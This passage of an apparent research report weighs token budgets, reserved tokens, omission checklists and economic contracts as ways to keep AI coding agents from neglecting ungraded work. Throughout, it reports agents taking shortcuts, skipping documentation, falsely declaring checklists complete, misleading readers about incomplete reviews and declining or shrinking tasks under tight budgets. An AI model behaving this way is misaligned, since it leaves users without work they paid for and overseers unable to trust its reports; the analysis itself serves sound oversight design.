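Only the model sees the countdown in a task budget, and the budget works only to the extent that the model follows it. Anthropic therefore recommends also setting a hard limit on each response.

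Anthropic warns that a budget clearly too small for the task can make Claude decline it, narrow its scope aggressively or stop early with a partial result. Its example is several hours of coding on 20,000 tokens, the smallest budget the system accepts. A refusal is easy to notice. Narrowed scope is more dangerous, because a fix without documentation can pass every test. Anthropic advises raising the budget before changing any other setting.

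The countdown can also be wrong. If the shop's software re-sends the full history with each request and also subtracts its own count of tokens, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up early. The shop would have accidentally created the kind of false shortage that led Cognition's Devin to take shortcuts. If the software instead replaces the history with a summary but doesn't pass on the remaining budget, the countdown starts again from the full amount.

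Even an accurate countdown of the remaining budget may affect some parts of the work more than others. Anthropic says Claude thinks less as the budget runs out. Checks and documentation tend to come late, so they may get the least thought.

Software can react to a shrinking budget without relying on the model to pace itself. Microsoft describes a system, TokenOps, that tracks spending across a run. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, it limits the reply's length or stops the run. In 27 trials, the average cost fell from $0.068 to $0.014 a run, and the share of runs that finished under the cap rose from 67% to 96%. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Telling the shop's agent to answer from what it has could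 also lead it to hand in the repair and skip everything else.

#### Training agents to keep to a budget

Telling agents about a cap made no difference in Nabi and colleagues' repair experiment, but training can teach agents to use updates on their remaining budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on tasks that take several turns, such as completing a user's request by writing Python. The models saw their total and remaining budget at every turn, but without training they struggled to succeed within it. Training with a penalty for exceeding the budget made them substantially more likely to succeed within it and to stay within it without being forced to. These gains carried over to budget sizes they hadn't seen in training.

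The reward covered only task success and spending, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to ungraded work. The different penalties would probably affect that work differently. Suppose the shop's agent has passed the tests, and writing the documentation carries a 10% risk of going over budget. One reward gives 1 for success within budget and 0 for any run that overspends, so writing the documentation lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.9. Another gives −1 for overspending, which lowers it to 0.8. A third subtracts something for every token used, so writing the documentation lowers the reward even when the agent has plenty of budget left.

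Lamb and colleagues found that the fixed negative reward generally produced the best compliance. By this calculation, that reward also gives the agent a stronger reason to stop as soon as it finishes the graded part. A developer could offset this by grading the documentation too.

### Tokens reserved for ungraded work

An agent that starts with the repair can use up the tokens meant for everything else. *Budget tokens for feedback loops*, a page of advice on running coding agents, recommends reserving some for validation, review and documentation checks. The simplest way to enforce this is to split the job. The shop could give one run 80,000 tokens for the repair and a second run 20,000 for the documentation. The repair then can't use the documentation's tokens, even if the agent gives documentation low priority.

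In the earlier model with returns of $\ln(1+e)$ and a budget of 10 units, the agent spent 1 unit on unmeasured work when the principal wanted 5. Reserving 5 units would close that gap, but the principal has to know the right amount in advance. If a repair takes 85,000 tokens, the split makes it fail while 20,000 tokens go unused. The second run also spends some of its tokens rereading code that the first run had already read.

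Ye and Tan propose a more flexible arrangement for teams of agents. A coordinating agent gives each worker its own budget, holds back 10 to 15% for unexpected costs and returns unused tokens to a shared pool. They tested separate budgets on 50 research topics, with one agent searching, one analysing and one writing the report. The allocations never exceeded the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens under a limit of 40,000 because the software can count a call's tokens only when the call ends.

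AI judges scored the finished reports. Scores varied much less among runs with a budget than among runs without one, but mostly because one run without a budget had failed badly. The judges didn't compare graded with ungraded parts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reserve protects work that nobody measures.

The shop also has to specify what work a reserve is for. If it reserves tokens for "verification", the agent may use them to rerun tests the shop already grades, or may keep reviewing after the reviews stop finding anything. *Budget tokens for feedback loops* suggests giving each pass its own question and a stopping condition.

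### Declining, asking for more and delivering part

Claude sometimes declines a job or delivers only part of it when the budget looks too small. A term written into the agent's instructions can allow it to do either, or to ask for more tokens, as long as it explains what it is doing. The shop then decides whether the rest of the work is worth paying for.

Agents often don't recognise when they need to use such a right. Lin and colleagues showed that stopping runs when the agent judged the task impossible would save many tokens, but agents often never made that judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made it in 62 of 169 failed runs, and GPT-5.2 Instant made it in 124 of 215. These judgements came from replays of finished runs, and an agent might judge differently while working.

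Lin and colleagues asked whether the task as a whole could succeed. An agent with enough tokens for the repair but not the documentation might answer yes, because the tests will pass, so the shop should ask about each part separately.

A right to decline can also go wrong in training. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model to make these forecasts with reinforcement learning alone, it either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Showing it worked examples first prevented this. If the agent has a right to ask for more and the shop always agrees, the budget stops being a limit. Ye and Tan suggest capping what each agent can request. The shop could allow one extension of a fixed size after the agent submits its partial work and a list of what remains.

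### A required list of what was left out

*Budget tokens for feedback loops* also advises agents to report unfinished checks explicitly when a hard limit stops them. The shop could require a form with one line for each item it requested: the repair, the new tests, the documentation, the security check and the refund test. Each line would start as "not done", and the agent would change it only when it had finished that item and could name the file or command that proved it, so the form would still be accurate if a cap ended the run early.

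This term also relies on instructions to the model, which agents don't reliably follow. Smyth and colleagues' agents often misled readers about incomplete reviews, even when asked to report what the reviews covered, and Greenblatt's agents sometimes falsely declared a checklist complete.

The form's main advantage is that it makes dishonesty easier to detect. The shop has to know what to look for when a report doesn't mention the documentation, but a short script can detect when the form marks the documentation as updated and the file hasn't changed. The shop shouldn't reject work merely because a line is marked "not done", and a developer shouldn't penalise that admission in training, or the agent may learn to fill in the form falsely. Nobody seems to have tested a form like this under loose and tight budgets.

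### Fixed price, cost-plus and payment by the token

Under a *fixed-price* contract, the maintenance company gets an agreed sum for each fix and keeps whatever it doesn't spend, as Hart and colleagues' prison contractor does. Under a *cost-plus* contract, the shop reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) concludes that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) gives a simplified version of the argument.

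Let $\tau$ be the probability that the written specification covers everything that comes up. If it does, the buyer gets a value of $v$. If it doesn't, the two sides have to agree on changes, and the buyer gets only $v_k$, where $k$ is the type of contract. Production costs the buyer $c_k$. Leaving aside the cost of writing the specification, the buyer's payoff is

$$\tau v + (1-\tau)v_k - c_k .$$

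A fixed price keeps production costs lower because the contractor keeps any savings, but it makes changes harder because each one means renegotiating the price. Suppose the work is worth $v = 100$ to the buyer if the specification is complete, which has probability $\tau$. Under a fixed price, production costs 40 and the work is worth 60 if changes are needed. Under cost-plus, production costs 50 and the work is worth 90 if changes are needed. The buyer's expected payoffs are then $20+40\tau$ and $40+10\tau$, so a fixed price is better only if the specification has more than a two-thirds chance of being complete. Complex projects take more effort to specify, so buyers tend to leave more gaps and have more reason to choose cost-plus.

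A fixed price might therefore suit a checkout bug fix with clear deliverables, while cost-plus might suit a redesign of the whole payment system. But the model is about changes that both sides know they need, so it doesn't cover missing documentation that nobody notices.

Some evidence on quality comes from construction. A 1986 survey of buyers and contractors on 36 building projects found that fixed-price contracts gave weaker incentives for quality. Bajari and colleagues summarise the survey and explain this finding with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Their own data cover 4,087 private building contracts in Northern California, of which buyers negotiated 43% and put only 18% out to open bidding. Larger, more complex projects were more likely to be negotiated, and negotiated contracts are usually cost-plus. The data show what buyers chose, but not whether the buildings were any better.

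#### What billing by the token rewards

Billing by the token is like a cost-plus contract, because the customer pays more when the agent does more. The supplier has little reason to skip the documentation, but it also earns money from waste. In Bai and colleagues' study, about half of the file views and edits by three of the more expensive models repeated an earlier action on the same file. The customer pays for these repeats even if the task fails. Competition from cheaper suppliers and the customer's own spending cap limit this waste.

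Billing by the token fixes the price of each token, unlike a true cost-plus contract, so the supplier also gains by producing tokens more cheaply. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that the supplier could secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. Customers might blame the weaker results on ordinary variation. Paying by the token can thus reward work that is both longer and worse. It also doesn't direct the extra tokens to ungraded work, since an agent with an unlimited budget can use them to reread the same files.

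### Weak incentives and pay for outcomes

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests keeping rewards for the measured task weak when they draw effort away from something valuable. The shop could pay the maintenance company a flat monthly fee, with no bonus for each bug it closes, and renew the contract if the work as a whole is good. The company would then have less reason to tell its agents to finish quickly. But it would also have less reason to fix bugs at all, so it has to care about renewal.

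A developer could do something similar in training by reducing the reward for passing tests. In the model with $\lambda = 0.8$ and a budget of 10 units, halving the reward for measured work doubles the effort on unmeasured work from 1 unit to 2. Removing the reward entirely gives the ideal split, because the agent then acts only on its concern for the principal. This works only if the agent has that concern. An agent that gets no reward for passing tests may also never learn to repair code. The construction survey and the factory bonuses in Fujian support using weak incentives for people, but no experiment has tested how such incentives affect agents' ungraded work.

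Under *pay for outcomes*, by contrast, the maintenance company earns money only when a fix succeeds, so the shop no longer pays for failed runs. But if success means passing the tests, the company has a financial reason to neglect work the tests don't check. For example, if it earns $10 for each passing fix and documentation costs it $1 in tokens, skipping the documentation raises its profit by $1 per fix.

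A broader definition of success would help. The shop could hold back part of the fee for 60 days and pay it only if no customer is charged twice and nobody complains about refunds. This rewards some quality that the tests miss. But complaints can have other causes, and out-of-date documentation may cause trouble only after the 60 days. The company might also turn down difficult bugs.

### Paying on a statistical test of quality

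Saig and colleagues calculate how much a buyer must pay when its check on quality is unreliable. In their model, a company chooses between text generators that differ in cost, and the buyer can't see which one the company uses. An automatic evaluator scores each result, and the contract sets a payment for each score. Payments can't be negative, so the buyer can withhold a bonus but can't impose a fine.

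The same reasoning applies to the shop's documentation. Suppose the ordinary price covers the repair and a hasty page. A careful page costs the maintenance company another $1. A reviewer approves 80% of careful pages and 30% of hasty ones, and the company gets a bonus of $t$ for each approved page. Careful work pays if

$$0.8t - 1 \ge 0.3t,$$

so the bonus must be at least $2. The company then earns an average bonus of $1.60 for each careful page, $0.60 more than the page costs it. The shop pays this extra amount because its reviewer makes mistakes.

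Saig and colleagues' main theorem gives the same answer in the language of statistical tests. Let $FP$ be the chance that bad work passes, $FN$ the chance that good work fails and $TP = 1 - FN$ the chance that good work passes. If careful work costs at most $b$ more, the smallest maximum payment and the smallest average payment are

$$\frac{b}{1-(FP+FN)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{b}{1-FP/TP}.$$

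In the example, these are $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and $1/(1-0.375) = 1.60$. The theorem also covers cases with several kinds of cheaper work, where the contract must use the test with the best worst-case result across them.

The required bonus depends on how well the reviewer can tell careful pages from hasty ones. If the reviewer approved 70% of hasty pages, the bonus would have to be $10. If the reviewer checked only whether the page exists, careful and hasty pages would pass equally often, and no bonus would make careful work worthwhile. The contract can therefore protect only quality that the reviewer detects at least some of the time.

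If the shop reviews a random quarter of the pages instead of all of them, a bonus of $8 on each page it reviews and approves gives the company the same incentive at the same average cost. This works because the company, unlike a deployed model, knows the terms and responds to money. A company that dislikes risk would want a somewhat larger bonus.

Paying one bonus for a group of pages can make it profitable to rush one of them. Suppose the shop pays a bonus for every three fixed pages if the reviewer approves at least two. A company that rushes one of the three saves $1, and its chance of the bonus falls only from 90% to 74%. The bonus would have to be $6.25 to prevent this, slightly more than the $6 total for three separate bonuses of $2.

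The shop may also not know how much extra the company spends to do careful work. If the extra cost could be anything from $0.60 to $1, a $2 bonus is always enough, but $1.20 would be enough if the true figure is $0.60. Saig and colleagues prove that this uncertainty never makes the shop overpay by a factor greater than the highest possible extra cost divided by the lowest, which here is about 1.7.

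The researchers calculated contracts from the benchmark scores and estimated running costs of three sizes of Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are now old models. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15%. The easier set needed the larger payment because the large and small models performed more similarly on it. For conversations that an AI judge scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base amount for middle scores and more for the highest. No company worked under any of these contracts, so the study doesn't show how suppliers would respond, including whether they would learn to please the judge.

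### Contracts inside agent systems

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) builds contracts into the agents' environment. At each step, a principal offers an agent payments that depend on what happens next. These payments become part of the reward that the agent learns from, so they affect its behavior directly. Both sides learn how to respond to each other.

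In one of their small examples, an action that costs the agent 0.8 leads to a good outcome 90% of the time, and a free action does so 10% of the time. In a final step, where the agent has no later rewards to consider, a payment of 1 for the good outcome is just enough to make the agent choose the costly action, since its expected gain of $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ equals that of the free action. The documentation example uses the same calculation.

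The researchers also tested a game in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do better if they leave each other's coins alone, but selfish agents take them anyway. With learned payments worth just over 30% of their total reward, selfish agents did about as well as fully cooperative ones. Spending the same amount on a flat share of the total reward worked much less well. So targeted payments can achieve more than general ones that cost the same. But these agents weren't language models, and the principal could see everything it paid for.

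A follow-up paper, *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), considers agents with mistaken beliefs about their environment. In small simulations, the principal had to promise these agents more to get the behaviour it wanted. Agents that misjudge how many tokens a task takes might raise a similar problem, but the simulations didn't involve token budgets or ungraded work.

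Ye and Tan's contracts are for language-model agents. Each specifies the inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resources, time limit, success criteria and conditions for ending the run. Software stops an agent that breaks the limits, because fining an agent that exists for only one task would achieve nothing. The contract is fulfilled when

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\phi_i] \ge \theta,$$

where $\phi_i$ is a condition, $w_i$ its weight and $\theta$ the threshold. The shop could make documentation one of the conditions. But if the tests had a weight of 0.8, the documentation and the report 0.1 each, and the threshold were 0.8, an agent could fulfil the contract without either of them.

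In the main experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. A contract with a cap of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. Average use was so far below the cap that the limit on rounds and the instructions about the budget probably explain most of the reduction.

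In another experiment, agents writing crisis messages under an explicit quality threshold used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant change in quality. The threshold made that quality one of the things measured. None of the experiments by Ivanov, Yılmaz, Ye and their colleagues tested whether a contract protects work that the agent expects nobody to grade.

### The terms compared

| Term | Route of effect | Evidence | Main weakness |
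|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sized from measured use | Software stops the run; the model has enough tokens for the whole job | Supplier's advice; data on how much token use varies | Doesn't help if the agent neglects ungraded work at any budget |
| Advisory countdown | The model paces itself | Lamb and colleagues trained small models to keep to budgets, but graded only task success | The model may ignore it, or drop ungraded work to comply |
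| Reserved tokens | Software keeps the repair from using them | Practical advice; one test of separate budgets | The principal must know in advance how much each part needs |
| Right to decline, ask for more or deliver part | The model reports a shortage and the principal decides | Lin and colleagues' replays | Agents recognise a shortage late or not at all |
| Required list of omissions | The model must make claims that a script can check | None under different budgets | The agent can fill it in falsely |
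| Fixed price | The deployer or supplier keeps what it saves | Economic theory; a construction survey | Rewards cutting quality that the contract doesn't specify |
| Cost-plus or payment by the token | The customer pays for extra work | The same theory and survey; data on repeated actions | Rewards waste |
| Weak incentives on the measured part | The deployer has less reason to favour it; a developer can also change the training reward | Studies of human workers | Measured work may suffer too |
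| Pay for outcomes | The deployer or supplier bears the cost of failure | Theory; simulations without language models | A narrow definition of success increases neglect |
| Pay on a statistical test | The deployer or supplier earns more by doing careful work | Saig and colleagues' proofs and calculations from benchmarks | Protects only quality that the test can detect |
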